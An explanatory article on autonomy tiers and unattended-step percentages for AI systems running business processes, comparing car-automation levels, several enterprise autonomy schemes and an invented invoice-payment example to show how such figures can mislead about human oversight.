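# Autonomy tiers and the share of unattended steps in AI-run business processes

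## What autonomy tiers and unattended steps are

Companies that hand office work to AI systems, such as paying invoices or settling insurance claims, often describe the arrangement by its autonomy tier and unattended share. The autonomy tier is a grade for how far a process may run without a person, on a scale that goes from L0 to L5 in most schemes. The unattended share is the percentage of the work that the system completes with no person acting on it or approving it at the time. A company might say, for example, that a process "runs at L3, with 97% of steps unattended". Schemes differ, but L3 here means that the system completes ordinary cases alone within a set scope and hands exceptions to a person. At L2, the system also prepares and carries out steps, but a person approves every consequential action.

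In May 2026 ServiceNow, which sells software for companies' internal services, presented AI "specialists" for finance, HR, procurement and other departments. Fortune (2026) reported that they complete entire business processes without human intervention and leave an audit trail. Some months earlier, Stone (2026) reported in *ServiceNow Launches Autonomous Workforce and EmployeeWorks* that a new ServiceNow tool "handles" over 90% of the company's own employee IT requests. That figure is a percentage of requests, so it can't be compared with a percentage of steps, and "handles" could include requests that a person helped with.

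A claim such as "L3, 97% unattended" does not support the conclusions that readers naturally draw from it. A manager may conclude that staff will have to deal with three invoices in every hundred, which can be badly wrong because the percentage counts steps and one invoice can involve several. An auditor may take "L3" to mean that somebody tested the system, found it fit to work alone and made sure that a person sees anything unusual. That may be true, but the tier does not establish it. A customer whose bill went through the process will probably assume that nobody looked at it, and may hope that nobody needed to, but the claim does not show either.

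### Processes, cases, steps and agents

A process is a series of steps that a company repeats to reach the same kind of result, for instance everything it does between receiving an invoice and paying it. A case is one item that passes through the process, such as an invoice, a claim or a customer's complaint. Cases are easy to count because outsiders can recognise when each begins and ends.

Steps are harder to define. A step is a piece of work on a case, and whoever draws up the process decides how finely to divide that work. TechTarget's *Partial automation is the real promise of AI agents* gives the example of a workflow that looks like 10 steps in traditional software but becomes 50 smaller ones when a company breaks it down for AI agents. If a person still does one step, their share of the steps falls from a tenth to a fiftieth, even though the work as a whole is the same.

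Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that "AI agent" has no standard definition. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, whose definition is based on a language model directing its own process and use of tools. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) give a plainer definition, written with business processes in mind, in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*. They define an agent as software that can sense, decide and act. It takes in information from documents and other systems, works out what to do, and does it.

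Dumas and colleagues also sort the steps of a process by who or what mainly carries them out. A step is manual if a person does it, even with a machine's help, as when an employee registers an invoice after software has filled in the data. A step is automated if a bot with fixed rules does it, as when a bot takes an invoice from an email, extracts the data and enters it in another system. A step is autonomous only if an AI agent carries it out. The distinction matters most when something unexpected happens. A system with fixed rules may have to stop or request human input because nobody wrote a rule for the situation, while an agent can choose a course of action that no designer specified.

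An unattended step can be automated or autonomous, so a company could report a very high unattended share for a process with no AI in it if fixed rules did the copying, filing and paying. An agent can also do nearly all the work on a step that still counts as attended, because a person has to approve the result before the process continues.

### Where the scales came from

Grades of automation predate office AI by several decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles. Divers were reaching their physical limits and fully autonomous robots did not yet exist, so people and computers had to divide the work. The paper's scale of automation had ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and keeps the person out of the decision.

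Researchers on undersea vehicles in those years also distinguished between sharing control, where the person and computer work on the same task at once, and trading it, where the person gives the computer the whole task and can take it back. An L3 process trades control in this way. However, the undersea operator was expected to watch the displays while the computer worked, and the working definition of L3 does not require anyone to watch.

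Later researchers objected that a single scale of autonomy was too crude. They proposed separate grades for how a system gathers information, analyses it, decides and acts, since a machine may do one of these alone and leave another to a person. For example, a company may let software read every invoice without help but never let it release a payment, a difference that a single tier for the whole process would hide.

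The six-level numbering is familiar from cars. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, issued its levels of driving automation in January 2014, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). In the 2014 scheme, the driver watches the road up to level 2 and the system watches it from level 3. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the standard, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal", so a higher level was not meant as a better rating.

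The revised standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), assigns a level to the feature engaged at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels. This rule is worth applying to business processes too. A company's invoice process may have an autonomy tier, perhaps only for certain suppliers, but the company as a whole does not have one.

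The standard also defines each level by the role the driver is designed to have, regardless of what the driver actually does. Someone who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, even though they are neglecting it. Likewise, an office clerk who approves every invoice without opening it is still the approver, and the process is still L2.

IT readers may confuse these labels with the L1, L2 and L3 escalation levels in technical support, where a higher number means more skilled staff rather than less human involvement. L1 staff take the request and handle common problems. L2 technicians get what L1 could not solve, and L3 is for specialists, sometimes the product's developers.

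ServiceNow's first product in the line described above is called the Level 1 Service Desk AI Specialist. According to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (2026), it does relatively simple support work, such as giving employees access to applications and fixing network problems. Lagonsin (2026), in *ServiceNow unveils Autonomous Workforce & EmployeeWorks*, adds that it runs continuously and escalates cases to staff when it reaches its limits. "Level 1" here is the support desk's numbering. As an autonomy tier, it would suggest software that merely assists a person, whereas this product comes close to L3.

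### Attended and unattended

The terms "attended" and "unattended" come from robotic process automation, in which software robots operate other programs through their screens, much as an office worker would. At first the terms described where a robot ran and who started it. UiPath's *According to License*, a page in an older vendor guide, describes them as types of licence. An attended robot worked on the same computer as a person and could not run under a locked screen. An unattended robot ran in a virtual environment and could take work from a queue.

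Security was part of the reason for the split. UiPath warns in its current documentation that an attended robot must have no permissions that its user lacks. If a robot on an employee's computer could log in to the system for approving expense reports, the employee could pause it after the login and approve any report in any amount. UiPath therefore recommends attended automation for filling in and submitting reports. It recommends unattended automation, with credentials that an administrator controls, for approving reports that meet a rule, such as falling under a set amount. In this example, the unattended robot gets the more consequential job.

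When Microsoft introduced unattended robots to Power Automate in 2020, the first use it named was entering invoices into an old application (*Unattended Robotic Process Automation and AAD support now available in UI flows*). Microsoft's *Attended and unattended scenarios* defines unattended automation as involving no human interaction or decision, but makes an exception for approval flows because the approver is technically a "third party" to the automation. Under this definition, a company could have a person approve every payment and still count the automation as unattended in its percentages.

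Describing delegation requires a stricter definition than describing software. A step is attended if a person performs it or must approve it before the process continues, and unattended if the system completes it with no person acting on it or approving it at the time. A payment the system makes on its own is therefore unattended even if an employee checks it a week later. An audit trail makes that later check possible, but someone still has to do it.

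### An invented invoice process

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A company receives 10,000 invoices a month, and each goes through nine steps. A tenth step, resolving a mismatch between the invoice and the order, happens on 1,500 invoices, and a person always does it. The total is 91,500 steps a month.

The company considers two designs. In the L2 design a person approves every invoice. In the L3 design a person approves only the 1,000 largest and the system approves the other 9,000.

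| Step in the invented process | What happens | Times a person acts, L2 design | Times a person acts, L3 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | The invoice arrives and a case opens | 0 | 0 |
| Read | The system extracts amounts, dates and bank details | 0 | 0 |
| Identify supplier | The system finds the sender in the company's records | 0 | 0 |
| Match to order | The system compares the invoice with what the company ordered | 0 | 0 |
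| Check for duplicates | The system looks for an earlier copy of the same invoice | 0 | 0 |
| Assign account | The system books the cost to a category in the accounts | 0 | 0 |
| Approve | Someone or something authorises the payment | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Pay | The money leaves the company | 0 | 0 |
| File | The system stores the record | 0 | 0 |
| Resolve a mismatch (1,500 invoices) | A person settles the difference between invoice and order | 1,500 | 1,500 |

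In the invented L3 design, people act 2,500 times a month on 2,000 invoices. Of these, 500 are large and have a mismatch, so a person acts on each one twice, to resolve the mismatch and to approve the invoice. Another 500 are large and match their orders, so a person only approves them. The remaining 1,000 are smaller invoices with a mismatch, which a person resolves before the system approves and pays. The other 8,000 invoices that month go from arrival to payment without anyone looking at them.

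The claim at the start describes this process. The L3 design leaves about 97% of the steps unattended, but only 80% of the invoices go through without a person. The manager who planned staff for three invoices in a hundred would need enough for twenty.

The two designs differ only in 9,000 approvals. The same software reads the invoices in both, so it would record a wrong bank account number equally often under L2 and L3. The approvals give a person a chance to notice the error before the money leaves, but neither the tier nor the unattended share shows how often an approver would notice. The tier and the share would also stay the same if the company installed a better reader that made half as many mistakes, even though the invented process would then be much safer to leave unattended.

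A tier describes who is responsible for what, and a share describes how often people act, so a person can be responsible for many steps but act in few of them. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Under L3, the person responsible for the invented invoice process may be in that position, since they are responsible for 10,000 payments and present for 2,000 of them.

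Neither the tier nor the share of unattended steps measures error. An L3 tier is indirect evidence of a low error rate if the company granted it only after measuring how often the system goes wrong. Another company could adopt the same L3 design because it was short of staff, and it would publish the same tier and the same 97%. An outsider would have to ask for the error measurement to tell the two companies apart.

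## How L2 and L3 are defined and assigned

The car levels separate L2 from L3 by what the person must do while the system is running. At level 2 the driver still watches the road. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the revised car standard, the driver must also correct the system's mistakes and handle whatever it leaves undone. At level 3 the system does all the driving, but only in the conditions its makers chose for it, such as dense traffic on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat no longer has to supervise, but as a "fallback-ready user" they must be able to drive and must take over when the system signals them to.

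In the standard's example, a level 3 system for traffic jams comes upon a crash and issues a request to intervene, and the person takes the wheel and drives around the scene. After the request, a level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds. Some cars will stop themselves if nobody responds, but level 3 does not guarantee a safe stop. At level 4 the system has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, for instance by parking on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. A system that can do this only on some roads stays at level 3.

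The level depends on the roles that the designers intended, so nobody can determine it just by watching a car drive. SAE International provides a flowchart for assigning levels and notes that the flowchart's questions cannot be answered by observation. Two systems could steer equally well and still have different levels if one manufacturer tells drivers to supervise and the other does not.

### Taking over in an office

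An office worker who takes over from a system needs notice, context and time, as a driver does. Giving notice is fairly simple in a car because the driver is already at the controls. In an office, the request to take over usually goes into a queue. The worker may be busy with other requests or away on holiday, so the company has to decide who is responsible for the queue at any moment.

SAE International also expects the person in a level 3 car to react to evident faults without a request, which could include a mechanical failure they can feel. A clerk gets no such cue from an invoice with the wrong bank account number, because it looks like any other invoice. If the system does not recognise the error, nobody in the office is alerted.

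A clerk who opens an escalated invoice may need the order, the delivery record, past emails with the supplier and an account of what the system has already done, whereas a driver can see most of what matters by looking up. If the system passes on only the invoice, the clerk has to start again or trust the system's suggestion. People also have to know when to take over, and Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of AI agents misunderstood this.

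An invoice can normally wait much longer for an answer than a car on a motorway can. If the system is unsure on a Friday evening, it can leave the invoice unpaid until Monday, and the company usually risks nothing worse than a late fee. In the car standard's terms, an unpaid invoice is close to a minimal risk condition. The software can reach that condition without help, so in this respect an L3 invoice process resembles level 4 of the car scale more than level 3.

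That would not be true for a customer waiting in a live chat, or for a family whose insurer is deciding whether to pay for a hotel after a fire. It is also true only until the system acts, because waiting cannot recover a payment that has already gone to the wrong account.

Another difference is that a driver has only one car to take over, whereas people in the hypothetical L3 design act on 2,000 invoices a month, each with its own history. A team that keeps up when these invoices arrive evenly could fall behind if many arrive at the end of a quarter.

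*Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification for level 2 cars, divides a driver's readiness into availability, engagement in the driving and intention to intervene. A staff rota ensures only availability. An L2 approver is also supposed to engage with each invoice and be willing to refuse it, but this is hard to keep up when the system is nearly always right. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* makes the same point about a driver whose car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row.

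### What the same label means in different schemes

Writers on business AI have borrowed the numbered levels used for self-driving cars, but they define them differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates them with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. At L2, the user edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. At L3, the agent plans and carries out most of the work and consults the user about preferences and direction. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take control directly, whereas level 3 in a car is defined by the person's ability to take over.

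*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at ExxonMobil, describes a scheme with levels A1 to A5 for what a system may do. At A2 the system only gives advice, and people carry out every action. At A3 it acts under supervision.

The L0 to L4 scale in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) is the closest match to the working definitions of L2 and L3. On that scale, an L2 agent prepares an action and a person approves its submission. An L3 agent carries out reversible or low-risk actions by itself, within a policy and a budget.

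In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a scale for small and medium-sized companies that places similar arrangements one level higher. Level 2 is a "proposal engine", level 3 is an agent that uses tools with human approval, and level 4 is a system that handles standard cases and escalates the rest. Gorpynich, a company's chief technology officer, uses a different scale in the opinion piece *The shift from workflow automation to autonomous enterprises*. At L2, the system already decides and acts within limits, and people handle the exceptions. At L3, several agents coordinate their work across departments.

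*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), by the chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets out a sixth scale. Level 1 requires approval of each action, and level 2 requires approval of a whole plan or batch. At level 3, the system decides alone within set boundaries and escalates anything beyond them.

| Scheme | Meaning of the second level (L2 or A2) | Meaning of the third level (L3 or A3) |
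|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | User and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over | Agent does most of the work and consults the user, who may have no way to take over |
| Zheng and colleagues (ExxonMobil) | System gives advice and people act | System acts under supervision |
| deVadoss | System prepares an action and a person approves it | System carries out reversible or low-risk actions alone |
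| Koch and Wellbrock | System prepares decisions as proposals | System uses tools with human approval |
| Gorpynich | System decides and acts within limits, and people handle exceptions | Several agents coordinate across departments |
| Reavis | Person approves a plan and the system carries it out | System decides within boundaries and escalates the rest |

The definitions differ more than the table shows. Having a person approve individual actions is level 1 for Reavis, level 2 for deVadoss and level 3 for Koch and Wellbrock. Feng and colleagues place it at level 4, where the agent works alone and contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for something consequential. Letting the system run and sending exceptions to people is level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the author.

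The two invented invoice designs show what this does to a real label. A person approves every payment in the L2 design and only the 1,000 largest in the L3 design. A plain reading of the definitions gives these results, though a reviewer could argue about some of them:

| Scheme | Invented L2 design | Invented L3 design |
|---|---|---|
| Reavis | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| deVadoss | L2 | L3 if the smaller payments count as low-risk, otherwise L4 |
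| Zheng and colleagues (ExxonMobil) | A3 | A3 if the company can reverse payments or limit the damage, otherwise A4 |
| Koch and Wellbrock | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L4 |
| Gorpynich | Between L1 and L2 | L2 |

Both designs can receive the same grade under two of the schemes, even though the system approves 9,000 more invoices a month in one design than in the other. Feng and colleagues had one user and one agent in mind, so their levels indicate little about how many cases reach the user.

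The ExxonMobil result has a different cause. An action at A3 must have human approval, be reversible, or be one whose harm the company can limit in some way. A3 therefore covers both processes in which a person approves every action and processes in which a person approves very few.

At L3 as Koch and Wellbrock define it, a person approves what the system does, whereas at L3 on the scale in Reavis, the software would pay most invoices without human approval. A board that authorises "L3" with the first definition in mind could easily get a system built to the second, so the contract needs to name the scheme and preferably describe the approvals as well.

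### How ExxonMobil assigns a level

Most of these schemes define levels but give little guidance on how to choose one. Zheng and colleagues set out a procedure that grades what a system can do separately from what the company lets it do. They base this distinction on employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need permission, or may have authority only within a limited area.

The capability grades run from C1 to C5. A C1 system, such as a pattern recognition model, returns a result when someone calls it. A C2 system reasons well enough to help people decide. A C3 system, which the paper compares to a junior operator, can plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined. A C4 system, the "senior operator", can start from a goal and work out the tasks itself. A C5 system could run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt.

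The permission grades, A1 to A5, describe how people give up control. At A1 the system does a single task when a person calls it. At A2 it gives advice, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set the goal and the limits but do not approve individual actions, even irreversible ones. At A5 they set only the policy. A mistake at A3 is expected to be an unwanted action, while a mistake at A4 is expected to come more often from a bad design or specification.

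A reviewer then works through the following steps:

1. Assess the capability of the complete system. Several agents working together may rank higher than any one of them.
2. Read off the highest permitted level. C1 allows at most A1, C2 at most A2, and so on up to C5 and A5.
3. Ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, and who is accountable.
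4. If the risk is too high, go down one level and ask again.
5. If the risk is still too high at A1, do not deploy the system. It needs a redesign.

An advantage of this procedure is that a better model does not automatically give the system more autonomy. A new version might move the system from C3 to C4, but the company would still have to accept the risk of A4 before letting it act without approval. The company can also lower the permission later without reassessing the system's capability.

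The assigned level depends almost entirely on the third step, though, and the paper gives no test for it. ExxonMobil uses the risk questionnaires from its existing AI governance programme, and Zheng and colleagues tell readers to use their own or create some. Two companies could follow the same flowchart with the same software and reach different levels because one accepts more risk. An outsider who hears that a system runs at A3 knows that somebody judged the risk acceptable, but not how much risk they were willing to accept.

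The cap in the second step is also questionable. A simple bot that pays recurring bills by fixed rules would probably rank at C1, so the cap would let it run only when a person calls it. Companies have long used unattended bots for such work. This is often sensible, because a narrow task may need little capability. According to the paper, a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to reconcile with its table of caps.

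### Two ExxonMobil deployments

The first deployment looks for and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. A supervising agent passes each request to specialised agents that find gaps, read job logs or start repair jobs. Each of these agents is rated C3. Together they can act on an instruction such as "find and fix data gaps" by locating a gap, working out its cause and starting a job to fill it, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4.

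ExxonMobil runs it at A3, where a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt dependent data, introduce unnoticed errors or waste computing power. A3 was acceptable because the company can compare the results with the correct data, the repairs are reversible, and each agent works through only three or four reasoning steps at a time. The system also passes the user's identity to each tool, limits repeated loops and keeps an audit record that nobody can alter.

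A company can reverse a bad repair in this case if someone finds it, but the error may spread unnoticed to other systems first. Reversibility therefore depends largely on the ability to check results against correct data, which lets people notice errors.

The second deployment advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 written field reports a year. It searches databases and procedures, interprets drawings and helps calculate equipment sizes. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 because it can complete tasks that people define but follows a set route for each question. It runs at A2, so it recommends and the engineers decide and act.

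Both of the conditions that favoured the data system are missing here. There is no independent record to check the system's conclusions against, and many actions in the field are irreversible. The paper gives the example of installing wrongly sized equipment down a well, which the company cannot undo. The right answer also often depends on engineering experience that no one has written down.

Moving the system down to A2 does not remove this difficulty. The paper argues that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation before it becomes an action. But the reviewer also has no independent record to check against, and must rely on their own judgement and any verification tools the system provides. The paper's description of A2 warns that poor advice can make human decisions worse. A2 keeps the engineer responsible, but how much safer it makes the decision depends on how often engineers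 reject bad advice.

Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively. They report no outcome data for either one, such as error rates, intervention counts or comparisons with another level. They also leave for future work how much reviewers differ when they assign levels. The cases are useful examples of how to reason about a level and give good grounds for treating the two systems differently, but they do not show that A3 and A2 were the right choices.

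### Scoring by type of task

Telecommunications companies had autonomy levels for running their networks before the current interest in AI agents. The main schemes are 3GPP TS 28.100, from the body that writes mobile network standards; ITU-T Y.3173, from the United Nations telecommunications agency; and the levels of the industry association TM Forum. Their wording differs, but each divides network operation into types of task: carrying out changes, collecting information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and translating the operator's aims into instructions. Each scheme then classifies every type by whether people, the system, or both do the work.

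The pattern of answers determines the level. At level 2 the system carries out changes, but people still make the decisions. At level 3 people and the system share the analysis and the decisions. At level 4 the system makes the decisions, and at level 5 it also handles the aims.

The full pattern is more informative than a single judgement about "autonomy" because it shows which kind of work people have kept. It also fits the invented invoice process quite well. In both designs, software collects the information and makes the payments, and people help with the analysis by resolving mismatches. People make the approval decisions in the L2 design and share that work with the system in the L3 design, so the two designs fall at levels 2 and 3.

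But "shared" covers a very wide range of splits between people and the system. The answer for the invented L3 design would still be "shared" if people approved 9,999 invoices and the system approved one. The method also doesn't account for consequences, so approving a small stationery bill and approving a million-pound contract count as the same type of task.

A company that averages the answers can hide even more. Fully automating information gathering and payments would raise a process's average score, and readers could not tell from that score that people still make all the decisions.

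### Testing for a level

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy through "assisted evaluation", in which an agent attempts a set of tasks with a user available to help. In the first round the user gives no help, and an agent that reaches a chosen success rate is rated L5. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its actions, as at L4, then gives fuller advice, as at L3, and so on. The agent's level is the first at which it reaches that success rate.

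Such a test would at least connect the level to performance, which most of the schemes do not. But the level would depend heavily on the success rate the tester required. The same agent could be L5 at a required rate of 80% and L3 at 99%, so the tester would have to report the rate along with the level.

The test also conflicts with the essay's main argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. If the developer replaced the agent's model with a more accurate one and changed nothing else, the agent would need less help and could receive a higher level. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but a company might still decide to supervise the agent more closely than it needs.

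The same essay suggests that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it when either changed. For example, an agent that processes invoices might need a new review when it gets access to suppliers' bank details. These are early proposals, and the essay reports no trial of the test or the certificates.

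### Levels before and after deployment

In practice, an employee may choose the level from a settings menu. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025 and graded them on the five-level scale with the user roles. Thirteen of them, including ServiceNow's, were platforms on which companies build agents for business tasks.

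The index found a gap in autonomy between building an agent on these platforms and running it. An employee designs the agent, choosing what will start it, what it may do and what limits apply. Eight of the 13 platforms offer AI help with this work, and the index grades that help at L1 to L2 because the employee remains in charge. The finished agent often operates at L3 to L5. An incoming email or a change in a database can start it, and it then does the task without human involvement. The index names six products with this pattern, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx.

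HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents from templates, is one of the index's case studies. Its agents ask for approval by default, but the employee who builds one can change that. Agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues grade Breeze at L1 to L3 during design and L5 after deployment. It is also one of four products for which they found no documented way to stop an agent. Under the scale they used, the user should have an emergency off-switch even at L5.

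A manager who judges Breeze by watching a colleague build an agent would therefore see far more human control than the finished agent may be under. Responsibility is also harder to assign than in the ExxonMobil procedure, because the platform's maker cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. In the ExxonMobil procedure, one organisation assesses the system and sets the permission.

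The index is limited evidence of how offices actually use agents. Its compilers worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They graded the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, so the L5 grade for Breeze reflects what a customer can switch on and does not measure how many customers do so or for what kind of work.

### The case for and against levels

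The usual argument for levels is that they give people a common vocabulary. Reavis notes that regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers can all use the car levels to discuss the same vehicle. He estimates that most organisations with AI agents have no formal classification and decide autonomy case by case, but he bases this on conversations and unspecified industry surveys and gives no figures. The car levels became common because one standard was widely adopted. The business levels do not yet give companies a common vocabulary, because six schemes place the same approval anywhere from level 1 to level 4.

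The stronger argument for using levels within a company is that controls can increase with the level. Reavis suggests that the owner of a business process might approve a level 1 system, while level 3 might need a formal review board and level 4 the agreement of senior executives. Reviews might be annual at level 1 and weekly at level 4. He also suggests that a system could drop from level 3 to level 1 automatically during a security incident. Without grades of some kind, a company could only allow or forbid an agent, which deVadoss warns against.

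The main objection, which researchers also raised against the older scales, is that one number has to represent several things. Reavis accepts this, noting that level 3 autonomy over easily reversible actions carries a very different risk from level 3 autonomy over financial transactions. He suggests a table that sets controls by level and type of action. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act and which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that has access to many systems and often consults its user could do far more harm than one that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator.

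A numbered scale also makes the higher levels look like progress. Gorpynich calls the levels a "maturity curve" and considers moving from L2 to L3 a realistic goal for the next two to five years in areas with good data and controls. The researchers are more careful. Staufer and colleagues state that more autonomy is not necessarily better, and Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. Koch and Wellbrock recommend levels 2 to 4 for smaller companies and advise against starting with autonomous high-value payments, although their conceptual paper reports no field data. A company that treats the next level as a target may move up before it has the error measurements to justify the change.

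A process can also be assigned a level that its software does not enforce. Reavis gives the example of a policy that allows an AI system to change only test systems, although its login also works on live ones. He argues that software must block actions outside the boundary, and admits he does not know what an audit of a claimed level would look like. In the invented L3 design, requiring a person to approve the 1,000 largest invoices would provide little protection if the system's account could release a payment of any size.

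Levels are still useful despite these objections, which are good reasons not to publish a level on its own. In deVadoss's design, the level is one of 14 entries in a longer document, an "Agent Capability Contract". Other entries cover the responsible owner, the tools and permissions, the checks on the output and the conditions that require human approval. For the invented L3 process, such a document would state that the system may approve all but the 1,000 largest invoices and that a person resolves every mismatch. It would also state who looks after the queue, and that an invoice stays unpaid until that person has dealt with it.

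## How the share of unattended steps is counted

The capability contract that deVadoss proposes sets out what a system may do without asking anyone. The unattended share is a count of what the system then did, usually over a month or a quarter. A company can make the count by step, by case or by value:

Unattended share by step = unattended steps ÷ all steps

Unattended share by case = cases with no attended step ÷ all cases

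Unattended share by value = money in cases with no attended step ÷ money in all cases

The share by case is the same quantity as coverage, the proportion of cases that the system decides alone.

The invented invoice process has 91,500 steps a month. Under the L2 design, people perform 11,500 of them (10,000 approvals and 1,500 mismatches), which leaves 80,000 unattended steps, or 87.4%. The unattended shares by case and by value are both zero, because a person must approve every invoice before the company pays it.

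Under the invented L3 design, the unattended share is 97.3% by step (89,000 steps) and 80% by case (8,000 invoices). The share by value depends on the sizes of the invoices. Suppose the 1,000 largest account for 70% of the money and the other 9,000 are all the same size. Those 9,000 then account for 30%, and 8,000 of them are unattended, so the share by value is 30% × 8,000 ÷ 9,000, or 26.7%.

| Basis | Invented L2 design | Invented L3 design |
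|---|---|---|
| By step | 80,000 of 91,500 (87.4%) | 89,000 of 91,500 (97.3%) |
| By case | 0 of 10,000 (0%) | 8,000 of 10,000 (80%) |
| By value | 0% | 26.7% |

Between the two designs, the share by step rises by about ten points, while people stop seeing four in five invoices. The rise looks small because software already does the reading, matching and filing in the L2 design, and approval is only one of nine steps. But approval is the only step at which a person sees every invoice, so the count greatly understates the effect of taking people out of it.

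A finance director might prefer the share by value, since people in the invented L3 design still act on invoices that make up 73% of the money. Assigning a small number of reviewers to high-value invoices is sensible, but the share by value is a weaker guide to possible losses, because an error on a small invoice can lose more than the invoice amount. For instance, if the system saves a wrong bank account number in a supplier's record, later payments to that supplier may also go to the wrong account.

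Converting a share by step into a share by case requires knowing how the human steps are distributed across the cases. The invented L3 design has 2,500 attended steps, and its share by step is 97.3% however they are distributed. If each of those steps fell on a different invoice, people would act on 2,500 invoices and the share by case would be 75%. If they came ten to an invoice, people would act on only 250 invoices and the share by case would be 97.5%.

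A reader who knows the average number of steps per case can calculate the maximum share of cases that people acted on. In the invented L3 design, 2.73% of steps are attended and an invoice has 9.15 steps on average. That is about 0.25 attended steps per invoice, so people acted on at most a quarter of the invoices. The manager in the opening example, who planned for three invoices in a hundred, could have avoided most of the mistake by asking how many steps an invoice has.

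### How the figure can change while oversight stays the same

A company can raise or lower its unattended share without changing how much anyone checks. The table shows some ways to do this in the invented process.

| Change in the invented process or its count | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| L2 design: divide each of the eight software steps into five | 87.4% by step | 97.2% by step |
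| L2 design: treat approvals as outside the automation | 87.4% by step, 0% by case | 98.4% by step, 85% by case |
| L3 design: leave out 500 withdrawn invoices that people had worked on | 80% by case | 84.2% by case |
| L3 design: count only approvals as human involvement, and ignore mismatches | 80% by case | 90% by case |
| L3 design: have a clerk release all the smaller invoices with one click, unopened | 97.3% by step, 80% by case | 87.4% by step, 0% by case |
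| L3 design: count 400 invoices that staff corrected after payment as attended | 80% by case | 76% by case |

The first change brings the invented L2 design almost level with the L3 design, although a person still approves every invoice. This can happen without a company intending it. In TechTarget's example, a workflow grows from 10 steps to 50 when agents take it over, which would have the same effect on the count. Even splitting one software step in two raises the invented L2 figure from 87.4% to 88.7%. The shares by case and by value don't change, so there is good reason to ask for at least one of them.

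Shares by case depend more on which cases the company includes. People often abandon a case because it was difficult or slow. If a supplier withdraws a disputed invoice after a week of emails, a count of completed invoices omits both the invoice and the clerk's work on it. Most unattended cases are still counted, so the unattended share goes up.

The way approvals are counted can raise or lower the share. Microsoft's definition of unattended automation makes an exception for approval flows, and a company that followed it could report 98.4% by step for the invented L2 design, which is more than the L3 design gets under a strict count. Under the strict definition, however, a clerk who releases hundreds of unopened invoices with one click turns all of them into attended cases. No version of the share measures whether such approvals catch anything.

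Steps that people have to correct later are harder to count, such as a wrong payment that takes an employee an afternoon to recover. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) similarly describes how assignments that AI agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. The original step should still count as unattended, because nobody was there to stop the error, but a second published figure should show the share of unattended cases that staff reopened within a fixed period, such as 90 days. In the invented process, that would be 400 of 8,000, or 5%.

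### Upstart's automated loans

Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for banks and investors, publishes one of the better-defined measures. Its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, gives the "Percentage of Loans Fully Automated" as 91% for the second quarter of 2026, down from 92% a year earlier. This is a share by case, which divides the number of loans "originated end-to-end with no human involvement required by the Company" by the number of all loans made in the period.

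Upstart's definition of "end-to-end" varies by product. For personal loans, it runs from the borrower's first request for a rate to when the money arrives. For car loans and home equity lines of credit, it stops at approval, because local rules and outside parties require people to act before the money goes out. Upstart leaves out its revolving credit product, Cash Line, because one approval can lead to many withdrawals that involve no further automation. This probably makes the figure more accurate, since each withdrawal would otherwise count as another automated loan.

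The phrase "by the Company" also limits the measure to Upstart's own involvement. A loan could still count as fully automated if an employee of a lending bank or a car dealer did some of the work, so a borrower can't conclude from the 91% that nobody looked at the application.

The denominator is the number of loans made through Upstart's marketplace. In the second quarter of 2026, 19.7% of the rate requests that Upstart considered legitimate became loans. The rest are left out of both the numerator and the denominator, whether the software rejected the applicant, the applicant disliked the rate, or the applicant gave up when asked for more documents. Upstart plans to stop publishing this conversion rate after its 2026 reports because, it says, the rate no longer reflects business performance. Readers will then have less information about how many applications the 91% leaves out.

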